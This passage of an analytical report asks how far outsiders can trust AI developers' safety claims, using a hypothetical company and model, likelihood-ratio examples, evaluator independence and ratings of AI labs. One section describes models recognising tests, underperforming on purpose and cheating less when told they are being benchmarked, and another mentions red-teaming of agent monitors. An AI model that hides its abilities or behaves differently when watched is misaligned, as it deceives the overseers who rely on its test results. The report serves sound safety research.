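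METR does accept free use of the companies' models. It estimated that it used about $400,000 worth during its six days at OpenAI. At that rate, a year of continuous investigation would cost about $24 million, or a third of the money METR had just raised. An evaluator that depended on developers for that much computing would have a financial reason to stay on good terms with them.

Access makes outside evaluators more dependent on developers than money does. METR acknowledged in its OpenAI report that its work relies on good relationships with companies. While drafting the report and negotiating redactions, the investigators were aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and this affected some of their judgment calls. They stood by their conclusions and were candid about the pressure, but the same kind of pressure makes people doubt a developer's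 report on itself.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR itself said it did not intend to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

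Evaluators who work inside the company may learn more about it but also become more sympathetic to it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about thirty AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people more than to documents. He also warned that auditors find it hard to criticise colleagues they drink with on Fridays. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators might help, but each new team would have to learn how the company works.

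Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Unlike embedded evaluators, bank supervisors have legal backing, and the bank cannot remove them. If a public body chose Northmoor's evaluators, paid for their computing and guaranteed their access, the company would lose most of its power over them. Readers would then have to trust the public body, though it would have no stake in selling Tern.

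### What a check cannot observe

Evaluators can report only what has happened, however much access they have. They might confirm on Monday that staff review every flagged conversation, and Northmoor might end the reviews on Tuesday. Supporters reply that outsiders can keep checking. METR has already tested safeguards in operation. According to its *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. That work was published in March 2026, and a similar exercise at OpenAI followed in October. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses.

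Some invented numbers show what repeated checks can achieve. In the earlier example, the risk from Tern stayed within the limit if Northmoor went without its safeguards for no more than about 0.5% of the year on average, or roughly 0.26 weeks. Suppose that evaluators check once a week, that each check has a probability d of noticing that the safeguards are gone, and that Tern goes offline as soon as they notice. A lapse then lasts on average:

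1 ÷ d − 0.5 weeks

If d is 50%, that is 1.5 weeks, and the risk stays within the limit as long as Northmoor is no more than about 17% likely to drop its safeguards during the year.

But d depends partly on Northmoor. If managers hid the lapse well enough to cut d to 10%, the lapse would last 9.5 weeks on average, and the tolerable probability would fall to less than 3%. Estimating how well the checks work therefore includes judging the developer's candour, since d depends on how hard the company would try to deceive its evaluators and how likely it would be to succeed.

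Protected disclosure would raise d. If the law or a contract let employees speak to evaluators without permission and protected them from reprisals, an employee who knew that the reviews had stopped could tell the evaluators at once. In 2025 METR had to ask Anthropic whether any employee had reported a breach, and then accept the answer. It would not have needed to ask if staff could report directly to evaluators. Employees would have to trust the protection, though, and OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 may have made that harder.

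Routine incident logs would also help. According to The Decoder, METR responded to the Hugging Face attack by urging AI companies to log misbehaviour systematically and open the most serious incidents to deeper investigation. An evaluator could compare Northmoor's log with what customers and employees had seen. Missing entries would show that the company had failed to notice incidents or had chosen not to record them.

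All of this requires the evaluators to remain inside Northmoor for as long as Tern is on sale. If their access depended on a voluntary agreement, Northmoor could end it if their findings became awkward, so an approver would have to estimate how likely that was. A law or licence condition that took Tern off the market whenever access ended would make that estimate much less important.

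## How much a test result is worth when the developer reports it

If its outside evaluators left, Northmoor would still publish test results, and readers would have to decide how much to believe those results. Defenders of the system-only view say readers should judge only the tests, not the company. Supporters of organisational assurance reply that nobody can weigh a reported result without some view of whoever reported it. Simple probability can settle part of this disagreement.

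### The value of a reported pass

A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the claim is that Tern is safe, in the narrow sense that it lacks the dangerous capability, and the evidence is Northmoor's statement that Tern passed a bioweapon test. The ratio depends on three probabilities:

- p is the chance that a safe model would pass the test if the testers ran it properly.
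- b is the miss rate, the chance that an unsafe model would pass the same test.
- h is the chance that Northmoor's report follows the true result. In all other cases, Northmoor reports a pass whatever the true result was.

If Tern is safe, the chance of a reported pass is hp (the report follows the result, and the result is a pass) plus 1 − h (the report ignores the result). If Tern is unsafe, b takes the place of p. Dividing one by the other gives:

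likelihood ratio = (hp + 1 − h) ÷ (hb + 1 − h)

Suppose p is 95%, b is 5%, and a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that Tern is unsafe. The reader's initial odds that Tern is safe are then nine to one. After learning that Tern passed, the reader multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio.

| Chance that the report follows the result (h) | Likelihood ratio | Chance that Tern is unsafe after a reported pass |
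|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 16 | 0.7% |
| 90% | 6.6 | 1.7% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 5.6% |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the true values for any frontier developer. But they show that a reader who gives the pass its full weight of 19 is still judging Northmoor, by assuming that h is 100%.

Northmoor cannot solve the problem with a better test. For a perfect test, p is 1 and b is 0, so the ratio is 1 ÷ (1 − h). When h is 90%, the ratio is 10, about half the ratio for the ordinary test from a fully reliable reporter. Improving the ordinary test also helps less than improving the reporting. Halving the miss rate raises the ratio from 6.6 to 7.8, while halving the chance of an unreliable report raises it to 9.8.

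In this model, Northmoor reports a failure only when the test produced one, so h cancels out of the ratio for a reported failure. Such a report multiplies the odds that Tern is unsafe by 19, even if Northmoor's reports are usually worthless. Readers therefore need to judge a developer's trustworthiness mainly when it reports the result it hoped for.

Publishing more passes may not help either. Suppose Northmoor reports passes on ten separate tests, and one company-wide weakness, such as a habit of hiding bad news, would affect all ten reports. With h at 90%, the ten passes have a combined ratio of 6.4, slightly less than that of a single pass. Ten properly run tests of a safe model would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time, so ten passes out of ten are a reason to suspect the reporting.

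In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (2007), Littlewood and Wright found a similar effect in a model of conventional software. In one extreme example, 17,921 tests without a failure reduced confidence in the system's reliability from 99.6% to 66.8%. So many successes made it more likely that the oracle, which decides whether each test passed, was missing failures. The example depends on unusual starting beliefs, but it shows that good results can reduce trust in the people or tools that produced them.

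Doubt about a report also limits how much confidence further testing can add. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) describes a hypothetical safety system that handled 4,603 simulated emergencies without failing. If the simulations were realistic, engineers could be 99% confident that the system would fail less than once in a thousand emergencies. If they were only 99% sure that the simulations were realistic, their doubt about that failure rate could double from 1% to about 2%. More simulations of the same kind would reduce only the original 1%. People outside Northmoor must similarly assume that its reports are accurate.

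A safety case doesn't have to include an exact value for h. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* makes the same comparison in words, assessing whether the test results were more likely if the model was incapable than if it was capable. The reviewers thought numerical ratios would be too subjective. The tests also overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether they measured the right thing.

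An earlier paper, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), examined a seven-part fragment of the cyber inability template. A reader needed to be about 99.3% confident in each part to be 95% confident in the whole fragment. If one part were "the developer reported its results accurately" and the reader was 90% sure of that, they could be at most 90% confident in the whole, however good the other six parts were.

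### A second reporter

A report from another organisation can raise the maximum likelihood ratio if that organisation could have contradicted Northmoor. When two reporters run separate tests and their errors are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. If each is 90% reliable, the combined ratio is about 43 instead of 6.6, and the maximum with perfect tests is 100 instead of 10.

The benefit is much smaller if the second reporter depends on the first. The table uses the same invented probabilities as before. It assumes that reviewers who only read Northmoor's material are honest, and that anyone who runs a test reports as reliably as Northmoor does.

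| What the second reporter does | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance that Tern is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Reads what Northmoor supplies and never spots a misleading report | 6.6 | 1.7% |
| Reads the same material and spots one misleading report in five | 7.5 | 1.5% |
| Repeats Northmoor's test, with all its blind spots | 16 | 0.7% |
| Runs a different test with different blind spots | 43 | 0.3% |

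Even a reviewer with perfect integrity adds nothing when a file is incomplete, because integrity doesn't help anyone detect what is missing. METR faced this problem at OpenAI until it could estimate how many records were missing.

Reviewers with better access are more likely to spot a misleading report. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes several levels of access, from the lowest, where a company only makes claims about its internal tests, to the highest, where it shares full reports and red-teaming transcripts. Those documents could let outsiders verify the results and identify bad methods.

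Safety engineers call an argument "multi-legged" when it has several separate lines of support. Littlewood and Wright combined a leg based on testing with one based on mathematical proof that the program met its specification. In one example, each leg alone left a 12% doubt about the claim, and both together left 4.5%. Multiplying the doubts would have given 1.4%, which is too optimistic because an error in the specification could also mislead the people who judged the tests.

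In Bloomfield and Littlewood's calculations, the confidence gained from a second leg depends on how likely the assumptions behind both legs are to fail together. A single leg gave 81% confidence, with a 10% chance that its assumption was false. Adding a second leg of the same strength raised this to 89.1% if there was a 1% chance that both assumptions were false, and to 85.5% if the chance was 5%. If the assumptions always failed together, the second leg did not increase confidence.

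Evidence about an organisation can be one leg of a safety argument. The British safety case for software at the Sizewell B nuclear plant had one leg about the quality of the design process and another about the finished system. Northmoor could try the same with Tern, but if it supplied both the test results and the account of its own good management, a habit of hiding bad news would weaken both. Littlewood and Wright left staff competence out of their model for simplicity, though they thought it would clearly matter in practice.

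Separate organisations can still make the same mistakes. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite research showing that physicists overestimated the accuracy of their measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light, for more than a century. This happened even though the physicists could check one another's work. Two AI laboratories that use the same popular bioweapon test, or the same ideas about how to draw out a model's abilities, could easily agree on a wrong answer.

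### How reports mislead without lies

A low h does not necessarily mean that Northmoor is dishonest. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* points out that exaggerated claims are not always deliberate, because even developers find it hard to know how well their models perform. A report can fail to reflect the true result in at least four ways even when everyone involved believes what they write.

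Selective reporting is the easiest to quantify. Suppose Northmoor tries five versions of its test, with different prompts, and publishes the one on which Tern looked safest. If each version independently has a 5% chance of missing an unsafe model, the chance that at least one does is about 23%. The likelihood ratio of the published pass falls from 19 to about 4.4, although every figure in the report is correct. Northmoor could prevent this by announcing in advance which version it would publish, or by publishing all five.

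Weak elicitation means failing to draw out what a model can do. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, collected examples in which better methods changed the score dramatically:

- On some of Meta's cyberattack tests, other researchers used better methods and found much stronger performance. On one set, the score rose from 5% to 100%.
- On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic reported 0.21 for one model. METR had already got 0.51 from the same model.
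- Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

Stein-Perlman says he picked the most striking cases, so they cannot show how common the problem is. Google DeepMind's correction is also a point in its favour. But a team has less reason to look for a fault in its method when the faulty score lets the company release its product.

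Using the test during training can also produce a false pass. A developer might accidentally include the test questions in the training data, so that the model learns to refuse those requests but still answers similar ones. This can happen even if none of the questions are in the training data. If Northmoor tests each version of Tern, adjusts the training after every failure and releases the first version that passes, a pass is almost guaranteed. Passing a test that nobody used during training would be much better evidence.

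The fourth problem is that the developer can choose a favourable threshold. A developer that decides what counts as dangerous after seeing the scores can nearly always find a reason to place its model below the threshold. Stein-Perlman's main complaint about reports from the spring of 2025 was that companies mostly didn't explain why their results indicated safety.

| Subject | Reported result | What Stein-Perlman found missing |
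|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, biological weapons | Matched or beat human experts on three tests and did well on a fourth | Why the model was still below the danger threshold, and what result would have put it above |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, biological weapons | Scores on six multiple-choice tests | Human scores, or a statement of which scores would be worrying |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, biological weapons | Scores on many tests, often with thresholds | What most of the thresholds meant, and which tests decided the matter |
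| OpenAI's Deep Research, cyberattacks | 70% on professional-level capture-the-flag exercises | What score would indicate dangerous ability |

He argued that readers could not infer the published conclusion from the published evidence. Anyone who accepted the conclusion was relying on reasoning the company had not shown them. He did not show that these models were dangerous, and he thought Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest safety.

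### Later checks of published reports

A few months later, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more systematically and reached similar conclusions. It used a checklist from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers. Two analysts separately assessed most of the tests, all three authors settled disagreements, and each company had a chance to object.

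At least one of the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria fully or partly. None met the other seven, which included giving full details of elicitation and stating what evidence would prove the conclusion wrong. Both omissions matter for h, because outsiders need the elicitation details to detect weak elicitation, and they need to know what would disprove the conclusion to detect a threshold chosen for convenience. The three reports were among the most detailed available, so the average report was probably worse.

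Reed and colleagues also showed how much an omission can change a reader's impression. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the other three. One comparison probably understated human performance, because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

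OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, where the models had to choose a single correct answer. The test's makers later recommended a harder format, in which the model has to find every correct answer. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier format did not show. Because the recommendation came after OpenAI's report, this is an example of a developer giving an inaccurate impression without bad faith.

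Reporting has since changed less than the models have. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that more companies were running tests, but that "validity is weak, and external reviews are far from independent". Reviewers for the next edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, still found that companies sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

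More complete reports would help readers find such faults but would not remove them, since Northmoor could describe every detail of a bad test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for test results, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of a good test.

There is also evidence that developers report some scores accurately. Epoch AI reran GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, on the best available model from each of eight developers. None of the published scores differed significantly from Epoch's. Six of the eight were higher, but the average across all eight was only about 0.7 percentage points above Epoch's. Epoch's margin of error was two to three points, so it could not have detected a small exaggeration.

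This result is reassuring about outright invention, at least on a test that anyone can rerun. It is weaker evidence about private tests for biological weapons, where the developer wants a low score and outsiders cannot easily catch a false one. The same company could therefore deserve a high h for GPQA and a lower one for its weapons tests. Asking how Northmoor produced a particular result and who could have checked it would be better than relying on its general reputation.

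### Models that fool an honest developer

Northmoor could also report a result faithfully and still mislead readers, because the model itself can produce a false pass. It might deliberately underperform on a capability test, or recognise a test of its behaviour and act more safely than it would with real users.

In the formula, h then stays at 100% and the miss rate rises. Suppose an unsafe Tern has a 30% chance of recognising the test and hiding the danger. The miss rate rises from 5% to 33.5%, and the likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 19 to 2.8. The new ratio is less than half that of a pass from a developer whose reports are only 90% reliable but whose model cannot recognise tests. More honesty from Northmoor would not raise the ratio. Northmoor would need testers skilled enough to notice the deception or to design a test that Tern could not recognise.

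Models now commonly recognize when they are being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese models going from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

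In an automated audit of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal workings indicated that in 43% of transcripts it had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, credits Anthropic with investigating the problem but objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how those choices changed. Without such an estimate, a reader cannot tell how far to adjust the results, or in which direction.

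An outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a setting that tempted it to cheat on a task. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the setting was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate was 57% without that line and 53% with it. The experiment was a few days' work on one setting, and the author called it very tentative. If the effect is general, an honest report of the 7% would greatly understate how often the model cheats when it does not think anyone is testing it.

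In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially. Naming the wrong purpose moved the rate in the opposite direction from naming the right one.

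These findings are compatible because the line in peralice's experiment revealed to the model both that the benchmark existed and what it measured. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) also mentions recent results in which models did worse on tests that seemed to be about safety and better on tests that seemed to be about capability. A developer therefore cannot apply a standard correction for awareness and has to find out what purpose each model infers for each test.

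Some of the best testing methods require access that normally only the developer has. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an experiment from the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic's public report on that model. Anthropic suppressed an internal signal that seemed to represent the model's awareness of being tested. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, to a higher rate than in two earlier models under normal conditions but a lower rate than in a third. An outsider who could only send the model questions would not have discovered this.

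OpenAI has tried making the tests more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that takes real conversations with a recent model, removes identifying details, and uses them to simulate how a new model would behave after release. This should make the test harder for the model to recognise, and it covers situations that test designers might not think of. It would be less useful for bioweapon misuse, which is so rare that a sample of ordinary conversations might contain none.

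Candour still matters after a skilled team has found a problem. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model sometimes recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers. Anthropic needed competence to discover that some of the model's answers did not come from research, and candour to publish this. A less skilled company could have reported the same scores in good faith, unaware that its model had decrypted some of the answers.

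Even a developer with both qualities may be unable to rule out a danger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that current tests generally cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and that most risk tests tend to underestimate the worst case.

A critic of Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 asked in 2025 whether the card would have looked any different if the model had been deceptive and misaligned. The likelihood ratio expresses the answer as a number. If a dangerous model would have resulted in the same card, the ratio is 1 and the card is no evidence of safety, however long and honest it is.

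Northmoor could give a better answer if it had also tested earlier versions of Tern. A model learning to deceive its testers would probably have made some clumsy early attempts, so a clean history would be less likely for a deceptive model than for a safe one. Northmoor could also train ten copies of Tern to hide a dangerous ability, mix them with ordinary copies and ask its testers to find them. If the testers missed two of the ten, Northmoor would estimate its miss rate at roughly 20%, and a pass would be worth a ratio of about 4.8. The true miss rate could be higher, because a model that learned to hide an ability without anyone intending it might do so in a way the testers had never practised detecting.

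## Whether a developer's trustworthiness can be measured

Northmoor can estimate how often its testers miss a hidden ability by hiding one on purpose. There is no equally direct way to estimate how often Northmoor itself would conceal a bad result or drop an expensive safeguard. An assessor would have to infer this from surveys, documents, interviews and the company's record, and the resulting measure would have to be both reliable and valid. It is reliable if different assessors of the same company reach roughly the same answer, and valid if that answer predicts whether the company will be candid, competent and steady under pressure. Two assessors might both give Northmoor a B because its policies read well. That measure would be reliable, but it would not be valid if companies with a B dropped their safeguards as often as companies with a D.

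### Safety culture in nuclear plants and elsewhere

Researchers have applied both tests to safety culture in industries with many similar sites. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) covers 63 nuclear sites, 97% of those operating in the United States. In the summer of 2010, 2,876 employees and contractors, about 46 per site, rated how far they agreed with statements such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals". The researchers compared each site's average rating over 60 statements with its safety record in 2010 and 2011.

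The survey's site averages were fairly reliable, passing the usual threshold of 0.70 on a scale where 1 means no random error. But people at the same site often disagreed. The published figures imply that only about 6% of the variation in individual answers came from differences between sites, so an assessor would need answers from about 40 people to get a stable average. METR's fifteen or so interviews at Anthropic in 2026 would be too few to score the company's culture, though that was not their purpose.

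As evidence on validity, the table gives the correlation between the overall culture score and eight of the eleven performance measures. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and a negative value here means that sites with better scores tended to have fewer problems. A dagger marks correlations too weak to rule out chance.

| Measure of performance | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
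| Inspection findings about spotting and fixing problems | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22† |
| Safety concerns that staff took to the NRC | −0.21† | −0.36 |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23† | −0.30 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11† | −0.31 |
| Workplace accidents | 0.01† | −0.25† |

Over the two years, 13 of the 22 correlations with the overall score were statistically significant. Chance alone would have produced about one, so the link is probably real.

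The 2011 figures are better evidence than those from 2010, because going through an emergency shutdown may lead employees to rate their site's culture lower. Even so, a site with problems in 2010 probably had problems in 2011 too, and the researchers did not test whether the survey predicted 2011 problems better than the site's 2010 record would have. They also warn that their results cannot show that culture causes safety. Because serious nuclear accidents are so rare, the researchers had to measure lesser events instead.

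Studies in other industries have found correlations of a similar size. Morrow and colleagues cite a 2006 review by Clarke, in which the correlation between safety culture and accidents had an average strength of 0.22 across 25 studies where the accidents came before the survey, and 0.35 across six where the survey came first. It is encouraging that the link was stronger in the studies that surveyed first, which is the better design, although there were only six of them.

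A 2003 study of offshore oil and gas by Mearns and colleagues was less conclusive. Installations with better survey results tended to have fewer accidents and incidents, but none of the correlations was significant, and they were weaker in the second year than in the first. With only 13 installations, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant, so a link as strong as the one in nuclear plants could easily have gone undetected.

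### What a correlation of 0.3 shows about one company

If culture and safety performance have a correlation of 0.3 in strength, culture scores account for 0.3², or 9%, of the variation in performance. Suppose that both follow a bell curve. The probability that a company in the better half for culture is also in the better half for safety is then:

½ + arcsin(0.3) ÷ π ≈ 60%

An assessor who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. The culture score is more useful for finding the worst performers. A company in the better half for culture has about a 6% chance of being in the worst tenth for safety, compared with about 14% for a company in the worse half. A regulator with few inspectors would therefore have good reason to visit companies in the worse half first, but the score would be weak grounds for approving Tern, because approval in the earlier example required 99.5% confidence that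 Northmoor would keep its safeguards.

The observed correlation of 0.3 is uncertain. With 63 sites, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.06 and 0.51. There is also no accepted score above which a culture counts as healthy, so an assessor could say that Northmoor's culture was better than a rival's but not that it was good enough.

The choice of questions matters too. Nuclear workers almost all agreed strongly with statements about their own duty to raise safety concerns, and their answers had little connection with most of the performance measures. Statements about whether colleagues promptly reported problems were much more closely related to performance. At sites that scored low on those statements, more staff took concerns to the regulator, both in the same year and in the next. Northmoor would therefore learn more from asking employees what their colleagues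 do than from asking whether they personally care about safety.

### The FDA's attempt to appraise companies

The closest trial of judging companies instead of products was the FDA's precertification pilot for medical software, which began in 2017. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* describes a plan to approve software based partly on how much regulators trusted its maker. A company that passed an "excellence appraisal" would face a shorter review of each product, then supply data on how the product performed in use.

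Nine companies took part in the FDA's pilot, which appraised them in twelve areas, including leadership, staff, transparency, risk management, change control, testing and contractor management. These areas overlap heavily with the evidence that Barrett and colleagues want from AI developers. The FDA ended the pilot with its report *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), which concluded that the approach was impractical under existing law.

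Some of the obstacles were purely legal. A US agency needs special approval to ask ten or more people or companies the same questions, which limited the pilot to nine participants. The FDA could not make participants supply anything the law did not already require. It also had to use a single approval route, under which any conditions it set for a participant's product would have applied to similar products from companies it had never appraised. Few products were eligible as a result.

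New legislation could remove those obstacles, but it would not solve the problems of measurement. The FDA began its appraisals without fixed criteria so that it would not constrain the design of the appraisals too early, and the results were too vague to support decisions about products. The companies built software in different ways, and the FDA struggled to turn their information into a method that others could repeat. It collected 250 possible indicators and metrics, such as complaints, defects and withdrawn updates, but did not settle on a final set.

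FDA staff also took old product applications and replaced some of the documents with the results of an appraisal. They could work with either a bare statement that the company had passed or a detailed report. A summary of intermediate length was the worst option because it raised more questions than it answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal themselves. This suggests that the reviewers of Tern's safety case would need the full findings about Northmoor, not just a grade with a few paragraphs of explanation.

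The FDA found that data on how a company's processes performed over time were more informative than its written procedures alone. But it concluded that an appraisal could not replace separate reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk products. It could not yet identify even the low-risk products for which an appraisal alone would be enough. Product reviews were especially valuable for novel and higher-risk products, and Tern would be both.

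In *The FAA Software Precertification Pilot Program*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Jones (2022) complained that the FDA's report seemed to contain no key findings. This is unfair, because the FDA did learn about the limits of appraisals, but it is a reasonable complaint about validity. The FDA started from the premise that rigorous processes produce safe software, and a pilot with nine volunteers and few eligible products could not have tested it.

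### Ratings of AI developers

Two organisations publish detailed ratings of AI developers. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute released the latest edition of its index, which rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute's staff gathered public documents, news reports and test results, and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, using letter grades, and could weigh the indicators within each area as they liked. The overall score is the average of the grades for the six areas, on a scale with a maximum of 4.3.

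SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, rates only safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 50% on one it addresses moderately, and 100% on one it fulfils to the highest possible standard. The median framework scored 18% overall. A framework that combined the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 51%.

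The table compares the last three editions of the index with SaferAI's 2025 scores.

| Company | Index, summer 2025 | Index, winter 2025 | Index, summer 2026 | SaferAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | 20% |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | 21% |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | No framework to rate |

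Both organisations ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second. This agreement is weak evidence that the ratings are reliable, because they are not independent. The institute graded safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence SaferAI had collected.

The raters disagree most clearly about Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI scored them almost equally, while Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they looked only at written commitments. Meta's framework described threats and monitoring in more detail, whereas Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Other raters also counted safety research and reports on individual models. The disagreement is therefore partly about what to measure, so more careful scoring would not remove it.

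Neither organisation has published a figure for how closely its assessors agree. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, but it reports that its experts diverged over governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, where there was little evidence. Some found almost nothing to evaluate, and others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers. At SaferAI, one researcher scored each criterion and two others reviewed the result. The team then discussed the scores until few disagreements remained. SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores, so outsiders can at least challenge them. It also disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, which came third.

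DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in six months and then fell by more than half. The two indicators the institute added in the meantime don't fully explain the fall, because both concerned current harms and DeepSeek's grades also fell for risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Without the individual grades, outsiders can't tell whether the company changed a great deal in a year or the experts changed their minds about similar evidence.

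### Whether the ratings reward disclosure

SaferAI deliberately scores companies on what they write, and gives firm promises higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider". That makes sense if the aim is to hold companies to their promises, but a developer that makes firm promises it doesn't mean can outscore one that is honest about what it may do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they could overrate a company that makes detailed commitments and ignores them, and underrate one that has good practices but few documents. They also checked only whether a framework included a process, so a company could get credit for setting a danger threshold that was much too high.

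The index also covers conduct. Its experts considered reported harms from each company's products and assessed whistleblowing policies separately from how companies had treated whistleblowers. They found that the record did not match the policy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. If that is right, a rating based only on policies would have been misleading for four of the nine companies.

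Disclosure still helps a company's grade considerably. Information sharing is one of the six areas, and the top three companies all got their best grades in it. One of its indicators is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Disclosure is conduct that is relevant to candour, but it shows much less about competence or staying power. Anthropic's overall C+ includes a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for its preparations against extreme risks. A reader would learn little from the average about whether the company would maintain a particular safeguard.

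The institute cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. This is a serious problem for anyone using the index to measure trustworthiness, because the truthfulness of a company's reports is part of what they are trying to measure. The institute also warns that its focus on practices it can observe and document may undervalue safety culture.

### Why nobody can validate a rating against catastrophes

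Even if a rating were based on perfect information, someone would still have to show that developers with high scores cause fewer catastrophes than developers with low scores.

There are too few developers to reliably detect a correlation of the size typically found at nuclear sites. With nine companies, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, roughly twice the typical figure for nuclear sites. Researchers would need about 85 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3.

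The outcome is also too rare. Suppose that nine careless developers each had a yearly chance of 10⁻⁴ of causing a catastrophe, a thousand times the limit for Tern. The chance of seeing even one catastrophe in ten years would be about:

9 × 10 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.9%

A decade without a catastrophe would therefore look almost the same whether the developers were careful or careless.

Researchers could use smaller incidents as the outcome, as they did in nuclear power. But a reactor shutdown is hard to hide, whereas the public usually learns of an AI incident only if the developer notices it and reports it. A candid developer with good monitoring could have more incidents on record than a secretive one, so a valid measure of trustworthiness might seem to predict more incidents. Incident counts would be a fair test only if every developer had to record the same events in the same way and let outsiders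 check the records.

Companies also change their policies faster than researchers can study them. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, but the company released a substantially updated version on 24 February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A researcher who wanted to test over five years whether one stable policy predicted good behaviour would have had less than one year of data.

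### Narrow facts instead of an overall score

Supporters of formal inputs can reply that a safety case doesn't need a score for trustworthiness. It needs answers to narrower questions about what the developer has done. For Northmoor, these might include:

| Question | Where to look | Sub-claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did staff retest Tern after every change that the rules covered? | Version and test logs | 2. The deployed version is the tested one | Whether the rules covered the right changes |
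| What share of flagged conversations did staff review within a day? | Logs of the review queue | 3. Safeguards stay in place | Whether the system flagged the right conversations |
| Has anyone vetoed a release, and did managers obey? | Minutes and release dates | 3. Safeguards stay in place | Whether they would obey if the product were worth more |
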